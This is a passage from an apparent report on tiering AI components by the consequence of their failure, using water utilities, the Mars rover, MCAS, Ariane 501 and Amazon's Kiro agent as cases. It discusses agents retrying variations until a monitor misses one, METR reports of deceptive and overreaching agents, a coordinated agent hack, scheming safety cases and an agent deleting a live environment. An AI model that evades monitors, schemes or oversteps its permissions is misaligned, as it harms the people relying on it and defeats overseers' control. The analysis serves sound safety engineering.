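On these figures, a monitor that blocked what it detected would let through 10.8%, and allowing a person to overrule it could triple that. When Hossain and colleagues let the monitor block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, and the agent completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks.

Human approval therefore counts as a safeguard mainly when the person has an independent source of information, enough time and a practical way to refuse. An engineer has an independent source when inspecting the cracked part, but not when reading the AI's summary of its own plan.

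### Safeguards against a component that keeps trying

The arithmetic so far treats unsafe errors as accidents, like those of a faulty altimeter, which occur regardless of what its monitor checks. A capable agent working towards a goal might end up taking actions that its monitor fails to check, because it can try another route when the first one fails.

Suppose a monitor misses one unsafe command in 10,000, and an agent that meets a block keeps trying variations. If each variation has the same small chance of getting through, then after 10,000 attempts the chance that at least one has succeeded is:

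1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

An agent that learned from each refusal would need fewer attempts. This could happen even if the agent isn't hostile, as long as it treats the block as an obstacle to its task. How the system responds to a block therefore matters as much as the monitor's accuracy. If the first refusal stops the agent until someone has investigated, the one-in-10,000 figure still applies.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have completed them. It knew of no cases outside artificial scenarios in which agents took egregious actions to gain long-term power. Companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,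 reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Partitioning has the same weakness as monitoring here. Avionics engineers test a partition against faults such as a runaway program or a corrupted address. Those tests show that a program is unlikely to cross the boundary by accident, but they provide little evidence that the partition will hold against a program that can search for flaws in it. Agents in separate compartments also cannot count as independent safeguards if they can cooperate.

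Security engineers already design for opponents who search for weaknesses, and their methods suit capable agents better than failure rates do. The safeguards that hold up best are probably those that limit authority without having to recognise bad behaviour. An agent cannot spend from an account it cannot reach, however many times it tries, although this protection lasts only as long as nobody widens the agent's permissions. The thruster's timer circuit is a physical example, since it closes the valve after a fixed time whatever the software commands. An assessor could reasonably give such limits full credit, provided that the agent cannot alter them, and give much less to a monitor that has only been shown to catch accidents.

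## Can general-purpose models and agents be classified by consequence?

Tiering by role starts with a list of functions, but a general-purpose model has no fixed list. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* points out that the model that planned two drives on Mars is the same one people use to draft emails and analyse company finances. The worst effect of its failure could be a clumsy email or a lost rover, depending on the task.

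Assessors can instead classify the model in a particular position. A position consists of the model, its job, the data it can read, the tools it can use, the permissions those tools carry, and the people or systems that receive its output. If any of these changes, the old classification may no longer apply.

Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, divides work in a similar way. Tan split the structural analysis of part of a wing spar, the main beam inside a wing, into 17 units and decided for each whether to use AI and how to accept its output. A model wrote the program that defines the spar's shape, which had to pass 23 automatic checks before the analysis could use it. Established tools calculated the stresses without AI, and engineers made the final judgement where the evidence was incomplete. Tan does not rank these arrangements on a common scale, so the scheme shows how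 to divide a model's work but does not provide tiers.

There is some evidence that a model's position in a system can matter more than the choice of model. *From Rule-based to Agentic* (2026) tested language models that regulate pumps in urban drainage systems and reported no statistically distinguishable differences between them when they worked inside the same strict workflow. This finding covers ordinary performance, and the models could still differ in how often they make rare, dangerous mistakes.

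### One model at a water utility

Suppose a town's water utility uses the same language model in three positions. The log summariser condenses maintenance records, the settings adviser proposes pump speeds for an operator to approve, and the pump controller changes the speeds itself, within hard-wired limits.

The pumps keep up the pressure in the town's pipes. *WaterAdmin* (Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) aims for 60 pounds per square inch (psi) and counts anything below 20 or above 100 as a violation. High pressure can burst a main, while low pressure can leave firefighters without water or let dirty groundwater seep in through cracks. Contaminated water can kill people.

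ECSS wrote its categories for spacecraft, but the same rule works here. Controlling the pressure is a Category I function because a failure could kill someone. Software that performs it is therefore in Category A, or in Category B if there is an adequate safeguard.

| | Log summariser | Settings adviser | Pump controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Condense repair and test records for the maintenance planner | Propose pump speeds every hour | Set pump speeds every hour |
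| Data and tools | A copy of the logs | Live pressures and a proposal form | Live pressures and pump commands |
| Authority | None over equipment | Changes speeds only with approval | Changes speeds without approval |
| Worst credible failure | A pump breaks down early because the summary left out a warning | Low pressure contaminates the water | Low pressure contaminates the water |
| Containment | The planner can read the original logs | The operator can refuse | Switches stop the pumps above 100 psi and start a standby pump below 20 |
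| Category | D | A | B |
| Possible disagreement | Does the planner still read the logs? | Is approval an adequate safeguard? If so, B | Do the switches protect the whole town? If not, A |

The adviser has less authority than the controller but gets the stricter category, because a tired operator may be a weaker safeguard than a switch. A scale based only on authority would reverse that order. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces such a scale from the OECD, an intergovernmental body. It ranks a system that acts unless someone stops it above one that needs approval. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, similarly proposes that failures become more serious as an agent moves from reading to proposing to executing. The survey describes this as a qualitative rule and adds that safeguards must get stronger at each step, as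 they do at this utility.

Some assumed rates show how much the safeguard matters. Suppose the model chooses a dangerous speed once in 1,000 hours, or about nine times a year. If the operator approves a quarter of those, roughly the share that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers let through with the best display, about two dangerous settings a year reach the pumps. If the switches fail once in 1,000 demands, a dangerous setting gets past them about once in 110 years. An experienced operator might do much better than the volunteers, but would have to catch more than 99% of the dangerous proposals to be nearly as reliable as the switches.

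That comparison assumes that the switches respond to every dangerous setting, which depends on where their sensors are. Water loses about 1.4 psi for each metre it climbs, so pressure in a street 30 metres above the pumping station is about 43 psi lower than at the station. If the station is at 50 psi, the reading is within the switches' limits of 20 and 100 psi, but the street gets only 7 psi. To keep the street above 20 psi, the low-pressure switch would need to act at about 63 psi or take its reading from the top of the hill. An assessor might accept Category B based on the limits alone, but would not after checking the town's elevations on a map.

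Assessors could disagree most about the summariser, even though it seems harmless. If the standby pump fails its monthly test, the summary omits the failure, and the planner has stopped reading the original logs, nobody repairs the pump. When the controller then lets the pressure drop, the switch tries to start the standby pump, but the pump does not run. The summariser's omission has left the controller without the safeguard that put it in Category B, so a strict assessor could put both the summariser and the controller in Category A. The utility can avoid this cheaply by having a conventional program send every failed test of protective equipment straight to the planner.

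Official guidance contains a similar gap. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with partners in six other countries. It includes a fictional assessment of an AI system that predicts when a generator will need maintenance. The only risk the assessment lists is that the operator might replace equipment too early. The opposite error, passing a failing generator as healthy, is plausibly worse. CISA does warn elsewhere that operators who rely on AI can overlook safety information that the AI missed.

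The guidance would probably favour the adviser over the controller. It recommends limiting AI's active control without a person in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Whether the controller makes safety decisions is debatable, because well-placed switches would keep the pumps within safe limits and the model would control only how they run within those limits. The utility could also put the adviser behind the same switches, which would be safer than either design in the table, although the ECSS table would still give Category B.

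Wen and colleagues advise against letting a language model control pumps directly, because it may break the operating limits, produce poor solutions or respond too slowly. In their design, the language model only forecasts demand, on a scale of five levels, and a separate trained model sets the pumps and valves. In simulation, the best version still broke the upper pressure limit in 7.6% of cases and the lower limit in 15%, which was better than the trained model did without the forecasts. But the trained model was trained with penalties for breaking the limits, which discourage violations without preventing them, so an assessor could not count that model as containment and the utility would still need the switches.

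### A general-purpose model plans a drive on Mars

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) has used a general-purpose model in much the same position as the settings adviser. On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres along routes planned by Anthropic's Claude, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Claude used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, and set waypoints for the rover to follow. The worst credible failure was the loss of the rover. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, became permanently stuck in sand.

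Three checks were in place to keep a bad waypoint from causing that outcome. Engineers first ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and verified more than 500,000 variables. According to NASA JPL, this ensured the commands were compatible with the flight software. Anthropic says it also projected the rover's positions and predicted hazards along the route.

The engineers then reviewed the plan. Images taken from the ground, which Claude had not seen, gave them a clearer view of the sand ripples beside a narrow corridor, so they divided the route more finely there. Because the engineers had this independent source of information, their approval counts as a real safeguard.

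Finally, the rover steers between waypoints with its own navigation system, AutoNav. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) describes how AutoNav photographs the terrain as the rover moves, builds a 3D map of hazards and plots a course. It can therefore avoid a rock that nobody on Earth noticed. However, it has only the view from the rover's position and cannot plan far ahead, so it might not detect that a whole route leads somewhere bad.

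Losing the rover would end the mission, so under ECSS rules an unchecked planner would be in Category B and one with an adequate safeguard in Category C. Category C seems reasonable here because the checks used different information and a rover can wait while engineers examine its route, whereas a water utility may have to change its pump speeds within minutes. The checks could still all fail if soft ground looked firm from orbit, in the simulation and to the rover's cameras.

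The drives are good evidence that this arrangement can work, but weak evidence of how reliable Claude is. By the formula for error-free trials, two successes rule out only failure rates above about 78%, at 95% confidence. The engineers had also corrected one of the routes, so the drives did not test exactly what Claude had planned.

### Attempts to grade frontier models

A few researchers have tried to apply criticality to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Some AI companies now write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In aviation, the criticality of a function determines how strong that evidence must be. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, point out that frontier AI has no comparable standard, so developers must decide for themselves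 how much assurance is enough.

Attaching a probability to the argument does not settle the matter. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks that had seven parts, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each part:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

They doubt that developers could reach such confidence for a whole safety case, particularly where it depends on predictions. Even if developers did, they would need to judge criticality to know whether 95% was enough.

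Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the problem in practice. DeepMind argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found no criticality analysis in the safety case, so the reviewers made their own from three factors used in the car industry:

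- Severity was at the highest level, because DeepMind was concerned with severe harm and the reviewers considered outcomes such as attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Exposure was substantial. DeepMind described the setting only as "internal deployment", which could mean its own offices or all of Google, including systems that serve billions of people.
- Controllability, the chance of stopping the harm once it begins, was uncertain. Scheming is covert by definition, and human overseers are prone to fatigue and automation bias.

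The reviewers concluded that the deployment was probably high-criticality. A similar profile in aviation or the car industry would trigger the strictest requirements, which the safety case did not meet. They added that this reflects the state of the whole field, not only DeepMind.

Their conclusion is reasonable for a deployment with such vague boundaries. But a single grade for "internal deployment" covers many roles, and an assistant that drafts meeting notes needs less assurance than an agent that can change Android's code. DeepMind could have supported a lower grade for some uses by specifying what the model could reach in each.

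*AI-DAL* (Cox, 2024) proposes a general scale, adapted from avionics, to help regulators decide how much protection an AI system needs against attack. Assessors consider how the system's total failure would affect the larger systems that contain it, the organisation that runs it, and people and society. They do not list threats or estimate their likelihood. Level A is for physical harm to people and mass disruption, Level D is for inconvenience, and Level E is for no impact.

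This is simple enough to apply to almost any product, but the simplicity causes problems. Any physical injury leads to Level A, so a bruise gets the same level as a thousand deaths. Level B is for "significant" economic harm and Level C is for economic harm at any scale, with no figure to separate them. "Total failure" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the log summariser stops working, in which case the planner reads the logs instead, or that it produces a bad summary, which could be dangerous if it leaves out a failed test.

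Cox also doesn't specify what developers must do at each level or how they should document it. The utility could therefore use AI-DAL to determine that its pump controller belongs at Level A, but not what work Level A requires or whether the pressure switches would reduce that work.

### Can anyone list everything an agent might do wrong?

A wrong pump speed is either too high or too low, but an agent that can write and run programs could output any harmful program, and nobody can list them all. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) draws on safety-critical industries to ask whether an agent's failure modes are well understood and bounded, and those of an open-ended agent clearly are not.

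Published lists of agent failures can help assessors identify possible failures, but they cannot supply the consequence grades. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates its examples by how far the harm spreads, whether anyone can reverse it, how much autonomy the agent has and whether anyone could detect the failure in time. It describes these ratings as the authors' own judgements. When consequences depend heavily on the setting, it assumes a typical high-stakes case, so its ratings would greatly overstate the consequences of failures by an agent that only drafts meeting notes.

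The best reply is that assessors need to bound an agent's effects, which they can do without listing the causes. The pump controller might choose a bad speed because it misread a sensor, followed instructions hidden in a log entry or pursued some goal of its own. In each case, it can only change the pump's speed. If the switches keep every possible speed safe, the assessor does not need to know why the controller chose a bad one.

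Classifying an agent by consequence works best when it has few possible outputs. *Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026) describes a language model for a water treatment plant. The model can choose only how much water to drain and for how long. In Wen and colleagues' design, a six-hour forecast for one zone has six levels, each with five possible values, so there are only 5⁶ = 15,625 possible forecasts. Engineers could simulate the effect of every one from a given starting condition. Ten zones would have far too many combinations to simulate, so engineers would have to test the extremes instead.

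The limit on a model's actions has to be enforced outside the model. The prompt in *Neuro-Agentic Control* lists prohibited actions, but a model can fail to follow its prompt.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) applies the idea to business software. A separate mechanism would check every action by an agent and block any without a valid authorisation. Goujon argues that the mechanism blocks every unauthorised action by construction if it covers every route to action, its security keys are intact, and the action carried out is exactly the one it checked. The design is conceptual and has no test results. It also guarantees only that somebody authorised each action, not that the action is safe.

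Safe actions can also combine into a harmful sequence. Each pump speed might be acceptable, but switching rapidly between two of them could cause pressure surges that burst a pipe. The utility can prevent this by limiting how often the speed may change. An agent with email and a web browser is much harder to limit, because its messages can persuade people to do things it has no permission to do itself. In Hossain and colleagues' invoice example, an agent leaked data using only permitted tools, which shows that a list of allowed actions may prevent little harm.

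An assessor who cannot list every way a general-purpose agent might fail can still set its tier by assuming the worst effect its permissions allow. This leads to a strict tier. But developers have no accepted way to meet the requirements of the strictest tiers with a large neural network, so in practice they would have to narrow the agent's permissions until an assessor could justify a lower tier.

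## How does scope creep make a classification wrong?

Scope creep is growth in a component's use, authority or connections after an assessor has set its criticality. It makes the classification wrong by changing the facts that justified the tier, even if the component works exactly as it did when it was assessed. For example, if an assessor gives an agent a low tier because its permissions are narrow, that tier is justified only while those permissions stay narrow.

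### Routes by which scope grows

| Route | Example | Assumption that stops being true |
|---|---|---|
| Greater authority | A drone operator raises the limit on descent speed | Even the worst output can do only a little harm |
| Wider operating conditions | Pilots start using a daytime runway detector at dusk | The tests cover the conditions of use |
| Reuse in a new system | Engineers move a docking model to a heavier spacecraft | The new system has the same inputs, limits and consequences |
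| Advice that becomes the decision | Operators follow a hydrogen forecast without looking at the sensors | A person makes an independent judgement |
| Added tools or permissions | An email summariser gains the ability to send messages | The assessors listed everything the component can do |
| Removal of a safeguard | Engineers leave out a thruster's cut-off timer to save weight | Something else will stop the failure |
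| Model update | A supplier replaces the model behind an unchanged name | The component in use is the one the team tested |

Adding a tool or leaving out a timer usually shows up in a configuration file or a drawing. Automation bias can turn advice into the decision without any engineering change, and the only trace is in how people behave. If a forecaster is wrong 2% of the time but operators overrule it only 0.1% of the time, 95% of the wrong forecasts take effect even if every override is correct.

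A change in authority can matter more than the numbers suggest. At the delivery drone's descent limit of 2 metres per second, a crash was like a drop from 20 centimetres. If customers complain about slow deliveries and the operator raises the limit to 6 metres per second, the equivalent drop grows with the square of the speed:

6² ÷ (2 × 9.8) ≈ 1.8 metres

The model's height estimates are no worse than before, but one bad estimate can now wreck the drone or injure someone underneath.

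An update can improve a model's test scores and still make the system more dangerous. In the earlier drone example, when 0.1% of the model's unsafe errors also defeated the monitor, one got through about every 900,000 hours. Suppose a new version makes half as many unsafe errors, or one in 2,000 hours, but 1% of them also defeat the monitor, perhaps because the model now relies more heavily on a camera that the two share. If the monitor still misses one in 10,000 of the rest, the rate becomes:

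0.0005 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.000005 per hour

That is about once in 200,000 hours, more than four times as often as before.

### How MCAS outgrew its hazard rating

Several of these routes occurred together on the Boeing 737 MAX. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up further when the aircraft was flying at a high angle to the oncoming air. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation agency NTSB, Boeing addressed this partly with software called MCAS. MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the stabiliser, the horizontal part of the tail.

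The first version of MCAS worked only at higher speeds and in conditions that airline pilots rarely meet, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority party's staff on the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. It activated only when a steep angle coincided with a high G-force, the extra load that passengers feel in a tight turn, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing's test pilots found that it handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

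Both limits applied to a single activation. If the pilots corrected the stabiliser with their trim switches and the measured angle stayed high, MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds later. The stabiliser could move about 4.2 degrees nose-down. Using up that range would take seven uncorrected activations at 0.6 degrees each, but only two at 2.5 degrees. The House Committee cites simulator tests in which the control column became too heavy to move after two activations.

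Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as major, the middle of the five severity classes. This rating depended on four assumptions about pilots, which Boeing based on FAA guidance and applied to all its models:

- Pilots would readily recognise the problem and could counter it with the normal controls.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls.
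- They would follow emergency procedures that they had learned by heart.

To check the rating, Boeing put pilots in a simulator and moved the stabiliser as MCAS would. The NTSB found that the tests left out the sensor failure that might cause that movement. A false angle reading would also make the control column shake, as it does before a stall, and set off alerts about conflicting airspeeds and altitudes. Pilots in a real failure would therefore have to diagnose several problems at once instead of the single one tested in the simulator.

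The rating affected the design, because a major failure condition did not require a second sensor. Based on failure rates alone, a hazardous rating might not have required one either. Boeing counted 25 activations of the stall warning, mostly from faulty angle sensors, in more than 240 million hours of 737 flight. That is about one per 10 million hours, roughly the limit for a hazardous condition. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor, however rarely it failed, because of the rule against single failures.

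Accounts differ on how carefully Boeing reconsidered the rating after March 2016. Boeing probably did recheck it, but not under the conditions that mattered most. The NTSB reports that pilots evaluated the changed function in a motion simulator and that the rating stayed the same. Investigators of the first crash found that the simulated activations had covered 0.6 degrees at high speed but never 2.5 degrees at low speed. The international Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard assessment or safety analysis, and that nobody had identified how the changes might affect the crew's workload.

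Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases a sensor gave a false high reading and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. On the first flight it did so more than 20 times in six minutes. On that aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault, eventually switched off the electric trim, and landed safely. Pilots could therefore respond as Boeing had assumed, but a safety case requires them to do so nearly every time.

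### What was wrong before MCAS grew

Scope creep explains only part of the failure. In November 2012, more than three years before the expansion, Boeing had two pilots deal with a runaway stabiliser during a tightening turn in the simulator. One reacted in about four seconds, but the other took more than ten and found the result catastrophic. An engineer asked colleagues whether they should rate the failure as catastrophic, since some pilots might not recognise it quickly enough. Boeing settled on a rating of hazardous for that manoeuvre, assuming that trained pilots would recognise the problem and work together.

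The House Committee found that six versions of an internal document mentioned the ten-second result between 2015 and 2018, but it found no sign that anyone had told the FAA. People at Boeing therefore knew about the weakness in the assumption about pilots when the limit was still 0.6 degrees.

MCAS also relied on one sensor before the expansion. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. The G-force condition should have provided some protection then, because a false angle reading alone would not have started MCAS in ordinary flight. The NTSB's description of the delivered version does not include this condition. If Boeing dropped it in the redesign, as seems likely, the expansion removed a safeguard and gave MCAS more authority.

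Boeing had also used MCAS before, on a refuelling tanker for the US Air Force. The tanker's version took readings from at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the column. The airliner's version had none of these protections, so the tanker's record was evidence about a different design.

The expansion made each older weakness more dangerous, because a pilot who was slow to react had less time and a faulty sensor could cause trouble during more of the flight. FAA (2022) lists the single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of stabiliser movement as separate safety issues in its review of the aircraft's return to service, so fixing only the last would have left the first two in place.

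Reassessing the function in 2016 would not have helped much if the assessors had kept the old assumptions about pilots. They would have asked whether an alert crew with no other alarms to deal with could counter a movement of 2.5 degrees, and they could easily have answered yes. A useful reassessment has to question the assumptions behind the old rating as well as update the numbers.

### Old software on a new rocket

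Ariane 501, the first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket, is a purer case of reuse. The rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence in June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the units that measured the rocket's position and motion. Their software was almost the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

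One part of that software aligned the unit before launch. It kept running for a while after lift-off because, on older Ariane rockets, this let the crew restart an interrupted countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. The feature was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but engineers kept it so the two rockets would have the same software.

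The alignment software converted several measurements into whole numbers with a limited range. The engineers had found seven variables that might exceed the range, but they protected only four to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They left the other three unprotected because they believed physical limits or wide margins would keep the values small. This was true of Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, and one of the unprotected values became too large to convert.

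The software treated the error as a sign of broken hardware and shut down the unit, as its specification required. The backup unit ran the same software and had already failed in the same way, so it gave no protection.

Unlike MCAS, the units gained no authority on Ariane 5, and losing them would plausibly have been just as serious on Ariane 4, so an assessor might have given them the same tier on both rockets. The mistake was to treat evidence from Ariane 4 as if it applied to Ariane 5. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's planned path out of the unit's specification, so the supplier had no requirement to test against it. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the problem.

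The same thing can happen to a general-purpose model. A company might correctly place a model in a strict tier, then support its safety case with a year of good results from another department. Those results could be accurate and still provide little evidence of how the model will perform in the new job, where the inputs are longer or the users ask different questions.

### A coding agent with an engineer's permissions

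AI agents can gain authority by working through a person's account. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an Amazon cloud service had gone down for 13 hours the previous December, after engineers let Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The newspaper's unnamed sources said Kiro had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

Amazon publicly disputed this explanation, blaming user error in the form of misconfigured access controls and saying that AI was not the cause. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, but the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Amazon argued that any other developer tool, or a manual action, could have caused the same result. It added that the interruption affected only one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one region.

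The two versions of events agree that Kiro had whatever authority the engineer's account allowed, and this matters most for tiering. An assessor who classified Kiro as an assistant that asks before acting would have given it little authority, but its role grew when someone set up that account with too many permissions. Neither version mentions a formal tier, so this is an example of authority exceeding an expected role, not of a company breaking its own classification.

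Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the same environment, but its argument works only if people and agents are about equally likely to do so. An experienced engineer might be more likely than an agent to hesitate before deleting a live system to fix a smaller problem. If so, permissions that are safe for the engineer can be too broad for the agent.

### Keeping a tier up to date

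Six measures could help assessors notice or prevent such changes. The table applies them to the three cases.

| Measure | MCAS | Ariane 501 | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced limits | Cap the total movement, not just each activation | Switch off the alignment software at lift-off | Give the agent its own account, with no power to delete live systems |
| Recorded assumptions | High G-force, 0.6 degrees, fast pilots | Horizontal speed stays within Ariane 4's range | Asks before acting |
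| Change-impact analysis | Simulate a failed sensor, with all its alarms, at low speed | Run the real unit on Ariane 5's planned path | Check what the agent can do through the account |
| Reclassification trigger | Higher limit or wider speed range | New rocket | New permission |
| Monitoring of use | Little help before the first crash | No help on a first flight | Alert someone when the agent acts without approval |
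| Independent owner | Can block the change until the safety analysis is current | Can demand a test on the new path | Can withdraw permissions |

Enforced limits do the most good because they work even if everyone forgets about the assessment. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* begins with one, recommending that engineers switch off the alignment function straight after lift-off and, more generally, run no software that the flight does not need. The equivalent for an agent is to remove any tool that its job does not require. But a limit protects only against what it restricts. MCAS was limited to 2.5 degrees per activation, but repeated activations added up to enough movement to crash the aircraft.

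With a list of assumptions, later engineers can see what they must not change without asking. Ariane's engineers had agreed on the reasons for leaving three variables unprotected, but the inquiry board found no justification in the source code. It concluded that the volume of documentation had unintentionally hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. The board wanted suppliers of mission-critical devices to declare the devices' operating limits. For the drone's height model, a useful entry would be "the controller never descends faster than 2 metres per second", along with the name of whoever must approve an increase. An entry such as "used under normal conditions" would be useless because nobody could tell when it had stopped being true.

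Change-impact analysis starts from a proposed change and traces everything that depends on it. This is harder when different organisations build the component and the system. ECSS's *Software dependability and safety* (2017) notes that a satellite's main contractor often has another company develop the software, and calls for repeated exchanges between the people who analyse the software and those who analyse the whole system. A company that rents a general-purpose model has less opportunity for such exchanges. The supplier doesn't know what the customer uses the model for, and the customer doesn't know what the supplier has changed in a new version. The customer can at least keep a fixed set of test cases from its own work and switch to a new version only after it passes them.

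A reclassification trigger is a rule that certain changes require a review of the tier, whatever the product team thinks of them. The seven routes are a reasonable starting list, along with any changes that carry their own legal duties. NASA expects a software safety assessment for each maintenance activity and for changes to older software a project has inherited. One of its questions is whether the software processes or displays data that people use for safety-critical decisions. If operators began to rely on the hydrogen forecaster, that question would catch the change, but only if somebody asked it again after the system entered service.

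Monitoring can show that this has happened. The utility with a model that proposes pump speeds, for example, could record how often operators refuse a proposal and how long they take to decide. A refusal rate near zero could mean that the advice is good or that operators aren't paying attention. Planting a few wrong proposals in a training session would show which. Monitoring is much weaker against rare failures. After landing, the captain of the flight before the first 737 MAX crash told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light. The NTSB's summary of what he reported does not mention the repeated nose-down movements, and the aircraft took off again with the same fault.

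The last measure is to give the classification an owner who does not answer to the product team. At NASA, the project manager and the agency's safety and mission assurance organisation must jointly decide whether software is safety-critical, and assurance staff keep a record of the decision. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that manufacturers have a safety function that is independent of the design organisation and has enough authority to influence the design.

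Agreement among many people is a poor substitute for independent review. On Ariane, partners at several levels of the project jointly decided which variables to protect, and they were wrong. For Kiro, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. This is a sensible check on individual changes, but a colleague with the same deadline is less independent than a safety office.

### Why a tier tends to stay low

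Raising a component's tier late in a project is expensive. In avionics, moving from Level D to Level C more than doubles the number of objectives, and the team may have already written the code. A team using a neural network may have no accepted way to meet the stricter level, and would then have to drop the feature or redesign the system. These teams have a strong reason to describe a change as minor, and they may sincerely believe it is.

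Boeing's records show how this can affect the description of a component. One of Boeing's main goals for the 737 MAX was that pilots of the previous model should need no simulator training. According to notes from a 2013 meeting, emphasising MCAS as a new function could lead to "greater certification and training impact". The employees decided to keep the name MCAS internally and to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing function. A Boeing employee authorised to do certification work on the FAA's behalf agreed to the plan.

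The House Committee accepts that the description was technically accurate and that Boeing gave the FAA some documents that presented MCAS as new. It could not tell whether Boeing meant to deceive anyone. For a tiering method, intent matters less than whether teams can avoid a fresh assessment by calling something an extension of an old function. If they can, honest teams will tend to do so too.

On 30 March 2016, the leaders of the 737 MAX programme approved the expansion of MCAS. Three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight manual and training material. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the expansion, and the House Committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot did. When Boeing rated an MCAS failure in a tightening turn, it had assumed that trained pilots would recognise the failure,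 so taking MCAS out of the training weakened a safeguard on the same day that MCAS gained authority.

The parties still disagree about who knew about the expansion. Boeing says that it told the FAA repeatedly and that FAA staff saw the change during test flights. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data* (2020), a news report on an official inquiry, suggests how this could be consistent with the FAA's surprise. The agency's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the people responsible for approving pilot training, who would have needed to act on it, said they did not.

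According to the news site HSToday, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that limitations in the process had contributed to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. A company could similarly complete every form in its AI policy and still have a component in the wrong tier, if none of the forms has a field for the component's authority at its last full assessment.

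Repeating the whole assessment after every change would be safest, but few teams have enough staff to do it. Suppose a company changes an agent's instructions, tools or model 200 times a year, and a full reassessment takes two engineers three days. That is 1,200 working days a year, or more than five full-time engineers for one agent. The engineers would probably start approving changes without much thought, which could be worse than having fewer reviews. If triggers limit reassessment to one change in 20, the work falls to 60 days. This works only if the triggers catch the right changes, so the independent owner should also examine a few of the other 190 at random.

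Even good triggers can miss a series of small changes. In June 2016, after a test pilot complained that MCAS was working against his trim inputs, a Boeing review concluded that "all changes are minimal" and that they needed no more flight testing. The participants also considered a false sensor reading and decided that MCAS would have a small effect compared with other systems' reactions. They may have been right about those adjustments, but the function they were adjusting had already gained a wider speed range and four times its original movement, and pilots would no longer read about it in their manuals.

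Different people had also reviewed different parts of MCAS. The chief project engineer told the House Committee that when he approved it, he did not know that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a ten-second delay could be catastrophic. Each fact was available within the company, but a reviewer who knew only one of them could reasonably have thought the risk acceptable.

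Small increases in the drone's descent limit can add up to a large one. Suppose the operator requires a new assessment only when a single increase exceeds 10%. Twelve increases of exactly 10% would raise the limit from 2 to about 6.3 metres per second without triggering an assessment, and the equivalent drop would grow from 20 centimetres to 2 metres. A better rule would measure each increase from the limit at the last full assessment. The second increase would then bring the total to 21% and trigger a new assessment while the limit was still only 2.4 metres per second.

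## What do capability thresholds catch that role does not, and the reverse?

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, so it still applies when a customer gives the model a new job. If a water utility turned its log summariser into a pump controller, the tier based on the summariser's old role would be wrong, but any weapons knowledge in the model would not change. However, developers have to predict which abilities would be dangerous and find out whether a model has them, usually before they know where people will use it.

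### From a threat to a safeguard

Developers start with a threat scenario, such as a small group releasing a biological weapon. They work out which ability would make the scenario much more likely and test whether the model has it. If it does, or if they can't rule it out, they add safeguards.

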